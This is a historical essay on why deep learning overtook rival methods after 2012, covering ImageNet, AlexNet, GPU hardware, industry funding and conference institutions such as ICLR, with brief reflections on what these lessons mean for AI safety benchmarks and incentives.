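Fei-Fei Li, who built that test, was hardly thinking about neural networks. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that as a doctoral student she built a dataset of about 9,000 images in 101 categories, checked the images herself, and noticed that vision programs improved when they learned from more varied pictures. After becoming a professor at Princeton in 2007, she wanted pictures of nearly everything, so she took about 22,000 nouns for countable objects from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea too far.

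Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that labelling the pictures with student helpers would take more than 18 years. They did it in two years by hiring workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. The team searched the web for each category's name and synonyms, added words for broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in other languages, including Chinese and Spanish. Workers then read a definition of the category and marked the pictures that showed it. Several people voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. A picture of a Burmese cat might need five, for example, while the general category "cat" needed fewer. When the organisers later checked 1,500 of the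 contest's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

ImageNet attracted little attention when Li's team published it in 2009, so she turned part of it into an annual contest. From 2012 the contest used about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Entrants also received 100,000 test images without the labels. They sent their programs' guesses to the organisers' server and learned the results when the competition closed, so they could not adjust their programs to fit the test answers.

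Each photograph had one official label, even if it showed several objects, because labelling everything would have cost too much. The organisers therefore allowed a program five guesses per image and counted a success if any of them matched. The top-5 error is the share of images on which all five guesses miss:

error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of images, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not.

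Suppose a program makes five guesses for each of four images and succeeds on an image if any guess matches its label. The first image shows a strawberry and an apple, and its label is "strawberry". The program guesses apple first and strawberry second, so it succeeds. The second image shows a whippet, and the program succeeds again because whippet is the last of the five breeds it lists. Its first guess for the third image, a container ship, is correct. None of its guesses fits the fourth. The top-5 error is 25 per cent. If only the first guess counted, the error would be 75 per cent. Choosing five categories at random would give an error of 99.5 per cent, and one entry in 2014 scored exactly that.

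The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and a measure that penalised a program less for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a ship. Both measures ranked the entries in the same order as top-5 error, so the organisers kept top-5 error, the simplest of the three. The matching rankings made the result harder to dispute, since a losing team could not blame the choice of score.

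### The results of 2012

Russakovsky and colleagues give the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the figure for 2015.

| Year | Entry | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners, winner | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, winner | Support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet), winner | Neural network | 16.4% |
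| 2012 | University of Tokyo, runner-up | Simple classifiers on hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, winner | Neural networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet), winner | Neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet), winner | Neural network | 3.57% |

The older methods in the table used features that researchers had designed by hand, such as summaries of the edges in each part of a picture, while AlexNet learned its features from the raw pixels. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained it on two graphics cards. They also entered a version trained on additional ImageNet pictures, which had an error of 15.3 per cent, the figure that many accounts quote.

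AlexNet beat the runner-up by 9.8 percentage points, or about 9,800 of the 100,000 test images. Chance would normally move a score by only about a tenth of a point. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The organisers had changed some of the categories, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but progress with the older methods seems to have been slowing.

Other entrants quickly adopted the same approach. In 2013, 24 teams took part, compared with 21 in the first three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks like AlexNet. Some teams were very small, and reputation did not decide who could enter or how well they did. One pair included a Californian high school student, though their error was 82 per cent. The winning entry, from a start-up called Clarifai, listed one person, Matthew Zeiler. Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone,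 had an error of 13.6 per cent and finished ahead of the University of Oxford.

By 2015 the winning entry's error rate was below the roughly 5 per cent that *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives for a trained person on the same task. The contest ended two years later.

### The evidence that a sceptic asked for

IDSIA's neural networks had won contests in 2011 without winning over the computer vision field, so a good score was evidently not enough. Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher at Berkeley who was a sceptic before 2012, recalls telling Hinton that to convince vision researchers, he would need results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. They regarded MNIST, where neural networks had done well for years, as a toy. Hinton took the advice, and Malik likes to think that their conversation helped to inspire AlexNet.

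Malik gave this account from memory several years later, and Hinton's students had their own reasons to try ImageNet. But his account shows why this contest counted for more than earlier ones. A respected opponent had said beforehand what evidence would persuade him. Vision researchers had also built ImageNet and competed on it with their own methods for two years, so they could hardly object that a rival had designed the test.

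Even then, one win did not convince everyone. When Krizhevsky presented the result at a conference in Florence in October 2012, LeCun called it proof. Malik remembers more debate. People asked whether other groups could reproduce the result, whether it would carry over from naming a picture's main object to locating every object in it, and what guarantee there was that training would find good weights. Sceptics and believers both set out to test these questions. Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley, including Malik, adapted the network to locate objects and got the best results so far on PASCAL VOC, an older contest that vision researchers trusted. In 2014 Malik was on a Berkeley team that used Girshick's method to enter ImageNet's object-detection contest.

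Years later, Malik acknowledged that there was still no convincing theoretical proof that training would work reliably, but he found the practical evidence compelling. Nobody answered the old complaint that neural networks were not convex, but it stopped mattering once many groups could get good results.

None of this concerns safety, but it suggests that people who want machine learning researchers to take safety more seriously could ask prominent doubters what result would change their minds, preferably on systems and tests the doubters already use, and then try to produce it. This works only when the doubt is about facts. Malik doubted that neural networks could recognise objects as well as his own methods, and an experiment could show that he was wrong. Showing that a safety method works would not persuade a researcher who already accepts that it does but thinks it costs too much.

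### Speech recognition, before and after ImageNet

Deep networks had proved themselves in speech recognition before they did so on ImageNet. Speech recognition systems still used hidden Markov models, the type of model that had won DARPA's contest. A statistical component estimated how well each short slice of sound fitted each hidden state. Around 2010 several groups replaced that component with a deep neural network and left the rest of the system mostly unchanged.

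The standard score for speech is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A ten-word sentence with one wrong word and one missing word has a rate of 20 per cent. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported that a deep network had cut the rate on a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, with the same 309 hours of training recordings. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well.

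In 2012 Hinton and colleagues at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint survey of such results. All four groups had found improvements, on different data, though the size of the gain varied. On speech dictated to Google's voice service, the error rate fell from 16.0 to 12.3 per cent, although the older system had learned from more data. It fell from 52.3 to 47.6 per cent on YouTube videos, and only from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent on broadcast news.

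The speech results make it less likely that deep learning owed its rise to one lucky contest. Even without ImageNet, companies would have had a strong reason to hire people who could train deep networks. But speech researchers recognised the improvement quickly because they had used the same score and shared test recordings for years, largely thanks to DARPA. The case for agreed scores in general is therefore stronger than the case for ImageNet as the one decisive event.

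### Hendrycks and Woodside's lesson for safety

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, applied this reasoning to safety in a series of essays in 2022. They argued that machine learning advances by improving measurable results on well-defined tasks, so anyone who wants the field to work on a new problem should first define a good metric for it. A metric turns a vague problem into one researchers can attempt, lets them compare unlike methods directly, and reveals small improvements that others can build on. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred scores that computers can calculate, because human judges are slow, expensive and inconsistent.

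They also pointed out that datasets outlast methods. In their view, someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that would still be useful today, because deep learning replaced so much of the earlier work, but could have built datasets or trained researchers who would now be professors. ImageNet stayed useful even though Li began it without knowing which method would win, whereas the layer-by-layer pretraining that Hinton's group was working on at the same time was soon obsolete.

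A metric also has to measure more than skill at one test. ImageNet did, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Exact scores did not carry over from one dataset to another, but the models that did best on ImageNet generally did best elsewhere. Their order stayed the same even on a dataset that researchers had filled with messy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible, so a team that climbed the ImageNet table was usually making real progress.

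The essay expresses less confidence about language models. Companies train them on vast amounts of text from the internet, so a high score may mean that the training text included similar questions. Benchmarks for language models also tend to combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models. Anyone who designs a safety metric now will face these problems as well as the special difficulty of measuring safety.

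The history also suggests that a metric is not enough without incentives to work on it and acceptance by the field. DARPA's first contests came with a grant at a time when speech researchers had little other money. Hendrycks and Woodside likewise say that the field needs proper incentives as well as a clear goal. In 2012 the challengers won on a test that the incumbents already accepted. Safety researchers who write their own benchmark must first persuade other people to care about the score, much as Li had to, even though she was an established member of the field she wanted to change.

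### How one score narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson give a stronger reason for caution. They searched their 90,000 papers for terms connected with five approaches to AI and estimated the rate at which papers on each appeared. The rate for deep learning began rising sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Since the field was growing fast, the other approaches' share of papers shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the growing of a single crop, and they think benchmarks were partly responsible. If researchers need a record score to publish in the best places, the safest plan is to take the current best method and improve it slightly.

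*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large neural networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which these networks excelled. Because the networks were opaque, researchers found them harder to judge in any other way and relied on benchmarks even more.

Several approaches flourished under benchmarks for about 25 years, so benchmarks alone cannot have narrowed the field. It narrowed when one method moved far ahead, and Koch and Peterson attribute much of this to the companies that had the data and computers to scale that method up. Some narrowing is normal in a successful science, and few vision researchers would want to return to hand-designed features. But the field did lose qualities that accuracy does not measure, such as the traceable conclusions of Bayesian networks and the guarantees of support vector machines. Both would be useful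 for making AI safe, so the contests that made deep learning central to the field may have made the safety problem harder.

This does not refute Hendrycks and Woodside. Koch and Peterson themselves list safety, alongside accuracy, as something a formal evaluation can prioritize, and they give clinical trials as an example of such evaluation. With a respected safety score, researchers could get credit for work that accuracy scores don't measure. But they would then concentrate on whatever the safety score measured, and a single dominant score could narrow safety research as accuracy narrowed machine learning.

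*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, develops this worry. It argues that tests of alignment, unlike tests of ability, have no ready-made right answer, because people must first agree on what counts as aligned. That is true in many cases, but the distinction is too sharp. Whether a system kept running after an operator told it to stop is as much a matter of fact as whether a photograph shows a strawberry.

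Their historical argument is more convincing. A new approach competes with methods that researchers have spent years tuning to the same tests, so it may look worse than it is. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but older statistical methods led the field until about 2014. Support vector machines looked better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the early 2000s, and a field that strictly followed its scores would have dropped neural networks. Hinton's group and IDSIA survived that period because some of their funders did not insist on winning scores. Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but add long-term funding and publication venues for work that does not fit them. By the same reasoning, a funder who pays for safety benchmarks would also set aside some money for safety research that scores badly on them.

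## The view that computing power, data and company money were decisive

Support vector machines outscored neural networks in the early 2000s, but in 2012 a neural network beat every rival on ImageNet by a wide margin. Computers and datasets had changed far more in those years than neural networks had. Another explanation for the reversal is therefore that cheap chips and large collections of labelled images made an old idea work, and company money then made the change permanent.

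Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave this explanation its best-known form in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Hooker says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. An idea can also lose because the technology it needs is not available. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get precise enough parts, and engineers had to rediscover his main ideas a century later. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by 1989, and Hooker similarly attributes much of the long delay that followed to computers that were bad at the arithmetic neural networks require.

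Software added to the problem. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules, and people who wanted a neural network mostly had to write it in a lower-level language. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but ordinary consumers didn't buy them, so nobody could afford to keep improving the designs. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) remarked in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that mainstream computers were improving so fast that such hardware soon became obsolete. LeCun (2019) told chip engineers in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the history of neural networks was "inextricable from hardware".

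### Why graphics processors suited neural networks

A layer with n inputs and m units has m × n weights, which form a matrix W. For an example x, the layer computes

h = f(Wx + b).

Each unit's output is a separate sum, so all the sums in a layer can be computed at the same time. If the program handles k examples together, they become the columns of a matrix X, and one matrix multiplication, WX, produces all m × k sums. Backpropagation passes error signals down a layer in much the same way, by multiplying them by the transpose of W.

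A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units has 45 million weights. Passing 192 examples up through it at once takes about 2.1 million separate sums of 4,096 products each, or 8.7 billion multiplications. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few cores that can carry out any sequence of instructions, but it works through them largely in order. A graphics processor (GPU) has hundreds of simpler cores that do the same operation on different numbers at once, because video games fill a screen with pixels that way. It also reads from its own memory several times faster than a CPU reads from its memory.

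Until the mid-2000s, these chips were awkward to use for anything but graphics. In 2006 Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, announced CUDA, a platform for writing other kinds of programs for them. According to Understanding AI, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was thinking of uses like weather simulation and oil exploration, and had no particular interest in neural networks.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much faster neural networks trained on graphics cards. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, the building blocks of Hinton's layer-by-layer pretraining, on a 240-core graphics card and on a dual-core CPU running the fastest software they could find. The smallest model trained 12.9 times faster on the card. The largest trained 72.6 times faster, cutting the time to process a million images from nearly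 35 hours to 29 minutes. A four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The recent networks of this kind that they found in the literature had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

Raina and colleagues had to adapt their methods to the chip to get these gains. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns took about 20 milliseconds, but the chip spent only 0.5 per cent of that time calculating and the rest moving numbers in and out. They therefore kept all the weights on the card and sent it images in large batches. A network that split each image into overlapping patches sped up only tenfold, because it needed many small multiplications instead of a few big ones. For sparse coding, a method that describes an image as a combination of a few simple patterns, they wrote a new algorithm to suit the chip, and it ran 5 to 15 times faster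 than the old one. The same card helped some ideas much more than others, which is consistent with Hooker's argument.

### AlexNet beside LeCun's earlier networks

AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type that LeCun's group had used to read digits since 1989. The table compares it with that group's 1989 network and LeNet-5. Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022 and describes it in *Deep Neural Nets*. LeCun and colleagues introduced LeNet-5 in a 1998 paper, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012).

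| | 1989 network | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 × 16 pixels, grey | 32 × 32 pixels, grey | 224 × 224 pixels, colour |
| Categories | 10 digits | 10 digits | 1,000 kinds of object |
| Training images | 7,291 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Weights | 9,760 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Passes through the images | 23 | 20 | about 90 |
| Hardware | Sun workstation | one 200 MHz processor | two graphics cards |
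| Training time | 3 days | 2–3 days | 5–6 days |

Accounts of the 1989 work give different numbers of weights, probably because LeCun's group published two networks that year. The other, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, seems to be the one called LeNet-1 in the 1998 paper, which reports about 2,600 weights for it.

The 1989 network, LeNet-5 and AlexNet took similar amounts of time to train. Each time, the researchers seem to have built about as large a network as they could train within a week. LeCun and colleagues wrote that they had not considered LeNet-5 in 1989 because it would have taken several weeks to train and needed more data than anyone had. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that the memory on their graphics cards and the training time they would tolerate had limited AlexNet's size, and they expected better results from faster chips and bigger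 datasets. Karpathy later took about 90 seconds on a laptop to retrain the 1989 network, which had originally taken three days.

LeCun's group had found that LeNet-5 made fewer errors on new digits as its training set grew from 15,000 to 30,000 to 60,000 images, and they concluded that still more data would help. They had no more real digits, so they added 540,000 distorted copies, which cut the error rate from 0.95 to 0.8 per cent.

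AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as LeNet-5 but only twenty times as many training images. With about 50 weights per image, where LeNet-5 had one, the network could memorise its examples and then do badly on new pictures. To reduce this risk, its designers used shifted and mirrored copies of the images, much like LeCun's distorted digits, and a new technique called dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the others cannot rely on them. The simpler unit function that Glorot and his colleagues had recommended the year before sped up training.

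The arrangement of layers mattered too. Removing any one of AlexNet's five convolutional layers made the results worse, though none held more than 1 per cent of the weights. Scale was the largest difference between LeNet-5 in 1998 and AlexNet in 2012, but simply making LeNet-5 a thousand times bigger would probably have given disappointing results.

### Why others with the same chips did not do it

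The two graphics cards used to train AlexNet cost about $500 each when they came out, which any computer vision laboratory could afford. Yet downloads of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its graphics cards, peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. If cheap chips had been enough, the researchers who already dominated computer vision should have been the first to benefit from them.

Researchers had run convolutional networks on graphics processors by 2006 and support vector machines, the rival method, by 2008, according to Raina and colleagues. But support vector machines had less to gain. Training one means finding the best fit within a fixed family of boundaries, so a faster chip finds the same answer sooner. Researchers with a neural network could use the extra speed to train a larger network, which learned better features. A support vector machine also has to keep many of its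 training examples and compare each new image with them. In the 1998 tests, an ordinary support vector machine needed 14 million multiplications to read one digit, more than thirty times as many as LeNet-5, although a slimmed-down version came much closer.

"Lottery" is a slightly unfair word, because if parallel arithmetic keeps getting cheaper, the ability to turn it into accuracy is a real and lasting merit. The match between neural networks and parallel hardware also wasn't entirely luck. Hooker notes that essays Hinton and Anderson collected in the 1980s had already argued that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. Nobody had planned, though, for video game sales to pay for those machines.

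Hinton's group was also unusually well prepared. In 2009 Krizhevsky trained networks on small colour pictures from the web, work described in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*. Others had struggled to learn good features from these pictures, and he got results in a reasonable time by dividing the work among several computers. That year the group also trained a speech network on Nvidia's graphics cards, using CUDA. Hinton told a conference that everyone should buy the cards, then wrote to Nvidia that he had just recommended them to a thousand researchers and asked for a free one, which the company refused. By the time the group entered ImageNet, it had three years' practice with these cards, as did IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory that won the contests of 2011.

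Both groups already believed that large networks would work and knew how to train them. A vision researcher who thought neural networks were a dead end had no such use for a faster chip. Long-term funding and cheap hardware were therefore probably both necessary. Hooker makes a similar point when she compares breakthroughs to the happy families in *Anna Karenina*, which need many things to go right. The chips and the labelled images arrived last, so they explain when the breakthrough happened better than who made it. Hooker also admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so her claim about the lost decades is plausible but can't be tested directly.

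### Company money before and after 2012

Companies had paid for much of what AlexNet needed, though for other reasons. Nvidia spent heavily on CUDA while its investors complained. Li's team could not have built ImageNet without commercial search engines and Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Companies' direct spending on neural networks did not always achieve as much. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to pick out cats. A year later, as Hooker recounts, other researchers did the same job with a few graphics processors. Their paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (COTS stands for "commercial off-the-shelf"), contrasts adding more machines with using chips that each do more arithmetic.

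The 1990s also suggest that commercial success alone is not enough to change a research field. In 1998 LeNet-5, a neural network, was reading several million bank cheques a day, and at one point LeCun's technology handled more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. Neural networks still went out of fashion. Researchers who tried them on larger and more complex pictures got poor results, so a profitable cheque reader gave them no reason to switch.

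AlexNet's methods carried over to other problems, and companies reacted within weeks. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed DNNresearch, a company with no products, so that a larger firm could hire the three of them by buying it. The journalist Cade Metz describes the sale in *Genius Makers* (2021). Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a small London start-up, bid by email in December 2012 while Hinton ran the auction from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where NIPS was meeting. He stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google. The price was almost nine times what CIFAR had spent on his entire research network in ten years, treating US and Canadian dollars as equal.

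Other companies recruited from the same small group of researchers. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to lead a new laboratory, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng in 2014. Both men had belonged to the CIFAR programme. Hinton and LeCun kept their university posts, so students could still train with them, but a new graduate could now earn far more by leaving academia.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, and nearly 70 per cent in 2020. They also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025, which counts notable models of any size, attributes nearly 90 per cent of those from 2024 to industry. Universities still produced more of the highly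 cited papers, so companies dominate research in general less than the building of large systems.

This money came too late to cause the breakthrough, but it helps to explain why no third AI winter followed. It has also changed the chips. Designing a new one takes two or three years and $30–80 million, by Hooker's figures, and a manufacturer needs a use that will last at least three years. So the safe choice is a chip that multiplies matrices for neural networks. Her example of a design that suits such chips poorly is capsule networks, which were meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication.

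*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) makes a similar point about spiking networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as brain cells do. These networks could save a lot of energy but are not widely used, largely because they do not suit standard hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the design behind most current language models. If manufacturers tune their chips to transformers, alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps, may look worse than they are.

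### What would make safety pay

Hooker's argument has an implication for AI safety, though she does not discuss the subject. A safety method that uses extra training, or one neural network to check another, runs on chips that companies already own. Someone who wants to replace today's models with a kind whose reasoning people can trace may have to compete against years of investment in hardware for neural networks. Replacing them could still be the better project, but it will look slow and expensive at first, and its supporters would need funders who expect that.

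As a partial remedy, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop methods for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, so that the methods are ready and manufacturers have a reason to build the chips. Safety researchers could do this too, but a manufacturer would want many more customers than safety research can supply.

The history of company money suggests that safety will spread when it suits what companies sell, or when somebody makes them pay for leaving it out. The usual example of safety that suits the product is RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, liability law and regulation all give companies reasons to make their products safe. They also thought these reasons could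 be too weak, because a company that fears being beaten to market may spend less on safety than would be good for everyone.

Other writers want to strengthen the incentives. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang argue for insurance. Their company sells such insurance, so they have an interest in the idea, but the mechanism is familiar from fire insurance for buildings. An insurer that must pay when an AI system fails has reason to set standards and inspect the system first. This works best when failures are frequent enough to price. A bank quickly finds out that a machine is misreading cheques, and can switch suppliers. But nobody has claims data on a system that escapes its developer's control, and the damage could exceed what any insurer or AI company could pay.

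A court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the company or the court. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes making AI developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages in proportion to the larger risk. Developers would then save money by reducing that risk. The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on judges being able to estimate how close each one came to disaster.

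## The view that new institutions and changed standards were decisive

A fourth explanation of the reversal is that deep learning won when its supporters gained influence over which papers were accepted. Companies could hire people who knew how to train neural networks, but reviewers and programme committees decided what conferences published. In the 2000s, many reviewers and programme committee members thought neural networks were a poor way to do machine learning. Supporters gave the approach a better name, founded their own conference and trained students who went on to review other people's papers. During the same period, machine learning researchers changed their standards for comparing methods.

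### From a protest letter to a new conference

The name "deep learning" had caught on by 2012. That year LeCun, Hinton and Andrew Ng organised a summer school called "Deep Learning, Feature Learning" at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012) reports that the *New York Times* put "Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs" on its front page in November. The summer school's title did not mention neurons, and vision researchers already cared a great deal about features. This fits Frickel and Gross's condition that a movement should present its ideas in terms the field values.

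Some reviewers still disliked the approach. Early in 2012 a letter circulated online in which LeCun told the organisers of CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, that he was withdrawing a paper. He wrote that his system beat the published results on three standard datasets and ran about ten times faster than its competitors, but that the reviewers had given it very low scores and had even criticised it for learning all its features. He said he would send the paper to ICML, a machine learning conference, and stop submitting to vision conferences until more of their reviewers understood this kind of work.

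The paper was almost certainly *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, by Farabet, Couprie, LeCun and colleagues, which appeared at ICML that year. It describes a convolutional network that takes raw pixels as input and labels each one with the kind of object it belongs to.

The letter is weak evidence that the field was closed to deep learning. It gives only the author's side, and rejected authors tend to think poorly of their reviewers. LeCun was also already known at CVPR, where he had been programme chair in 2006, according to the biography that CVPR published when he spoke there in 2015. ICML, an established conference, accepted the paper within months. LeCun also had a paper rejected after deep learning had become mainstream. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Paper Rejected*, NeurIPS turned it down in 2021, when he was Facebook's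 chief AI scientist and the reviewers did not know whose work they were reading.

The letter is more useful as evidence about standards. If LeCun described the reviews fairly, then a few months before AlexNet, a record score on datasets that vision researchers already used was not enough to get a paper into their main conference. Reviewers also had views about how a good system should work, which casts some doubt on the idea that scores alone settled arguments.

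In 2013 LeCun, who had organised an annual Learning Workshop in Snowbird, Utah, from 1986 to 2012, founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with Bengio. The biographical article *Yann LeCun* notes that it used a form of open reviewing he had previously advocated on his website. In ordinary reviewing, a few people read a paper in private and outsiders never see their reasons. At ICLR, authors first put their papers online, and anyone could then read and answer the reviewers' comments. A reviewer who disliked learned features would have to say so in public, and a rejection could no longer keep the work from readers.

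ICLR began as a refuge for unpopular papers, but its decisions now matter enough that people have reportedly threatened reviewers to influence them. The conference made reviews public but let reviewers stay anonymous. According to ICLR (2026), while reviewers and authors were discussing submissions for the 2026 conference, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the process, and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who oversee groups of papers) for a large share of the submissions. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied, and froze the discussion.

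### Whether ICLR changed the older conferences

Most of the papers at the first ICLR came from researchers who had already published at the established conferences. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012. Only 65 of them submitted to the first ICLR, but they accounted for 66 per cent of the submissions and 77 per cent of the accepted papers. Over its first five years, ICLR published only 6.8 per cent of the 5,359 researchers' papers, so it was far too small to have drawn most authors away from the older conferences.

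The older conferences came to resemble it anyway. Bao and colleagues picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, meaning words that were frequent there but rare in other abstracts from the same year. For each such topic t at ICLR, they then calculated

gap(t) = |frequency at NeurIPS and ICML − frequency at ICLR|.

The gaps shrank over the following decade, and the 50 topics ICLR had favoured most became more common at NeurIPS and ICML. In a wider set of about 580,000 machine learning papers, traditional topics declined later than at those two conferences.

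This does not show that ICLR changed the older conferences. All three could have been responding to AlexNet, which appeared at NeurIPS in December 2012, before ICLR existed. Bao and colleagues also cannot tell whether reviewers' tastes changed or authors began submitting different work. ICLR probably sped up the shift by giving the researchers who were furthest ahead a place to meet and publish quickly, but after the ImageNet results the field would surely have adopted deep learning without it.

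The supply of reviewers may have mattered more in the long run. ICLR's rules for 2025 required potential reviewers to have had at least one paper accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML. Under such a rule, accepted authors become eligible to review, so researchers who use the dominant method soon make up most of the reviewing pool. The blog post *The Deep Learning Gold Rush of 2015* describes academics leaving for Silicon Valley with their students, where Google had just announced a residency for people who had not yet done a doctorate. Many of those who left kept publishing, so they remained in the reviewing pool.

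The people who judge a field's papers also strongly influence who gets credit. In his 2015 *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, Schmidhuber accused LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who jokingly used that name for themselves, of citing one another heavily. But researchers in a few laboratories working on the same problem would cite one another heavily anyway, and their citations do not explain why their opponents switched to deep learning.

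### Dotan and Milli on changing standards

New judges matter most if they judge by different standards. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that deep learning rose together with a new way of comparing methods, one that suited deep learning.

Proponents of this view argue that researchers who are committed to a type of model work on the problems where it does badly, look for solutions within it, and promote whatever it needs. Neural networks needed large datasets, fast parallel chips and software that performs backpropagation automatically. As more people committed to neural networks, companies supplied all of these, which made it easier for others to start working on them.

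Dotan and Milli then ask why ImageNet persuaded people when other contests had not. IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory, had already won four vision contests with neural networks by September 2012. Neural networks were also still weak at causal and logical reasoning. One important difference was size. The 2010 ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories, while that year's PASCAL VOC, a better-established contest, had 19,737 images in 20 categories. When Li's team first published ImageNet, sceptics had asked why anyone would want thousands of categories when programs could not recognise even one object well. After 2012 many people took the value of huge datasets for granted. They also began to use far more computing power, and researchers at OpenAI found that the computation behind leading results had doubled about every two years until 2012, and then about every three and a half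 months.

A made-up example shows how the size of a test can decide the winner. Suppose that with n training examples, two methods have these error rates:

method A: 0.20 + 10/n

method B: 0.05 + 100/n

With 200 examples, A gets 25 per cent wrong and B gets 55 per cent wrong. With 10,000 examples, A gets about 20 per cent wrong and B only 6 per cent. Their error rates are equal at 600 examples. Both tests are fair, but whoever chooses the number of examples also determines whether A or B does better. Dotan and Milli draw similar curves, and say that neural networks generally behave like B as data or computing power increases.

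Finally, Dotan and Milli argue that preferring large tests involves social and political values. Collecting data about people reduces their privacy, and heavy computing uses energy and favours rich companies. They compare this to golden rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A. Even if the rice is cheap, farmers who grow it come to depend on a supplier, whereas farmers who grow local plants rich in the vitamin do not. Preferring accuracy to explanation is also a choice, and it put graphical models at a disadvantage. They conclude that the rise of deep learning was not simply objective progress.

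One reply is that deep learning also worked outside the tests. In slides for a CVPR workshop, a year after his protest, LeCun (2013) listed speech recognition, handwriting, object recognition and scene labelling among the areas where learned features had taken hold. By 2015, according to CVPR's biography of him, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and others had convolutional networks in their products. These examples come from an advocate, but a company can lose customers if its software mishears them, even if that software scores well on benchmarks.

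Deep learning also won where the conditions did not favour it. It won in Microsoft's speech tests, where it needed far fewer recordings than the older method, and in the small PASCAL VOC contest. For PASCAL VOC, Girshick's group adapted a network that had first been trained on ImageNet. Once somebody had trained a network on a large dataset, others could reuse it where they had little data of their own.

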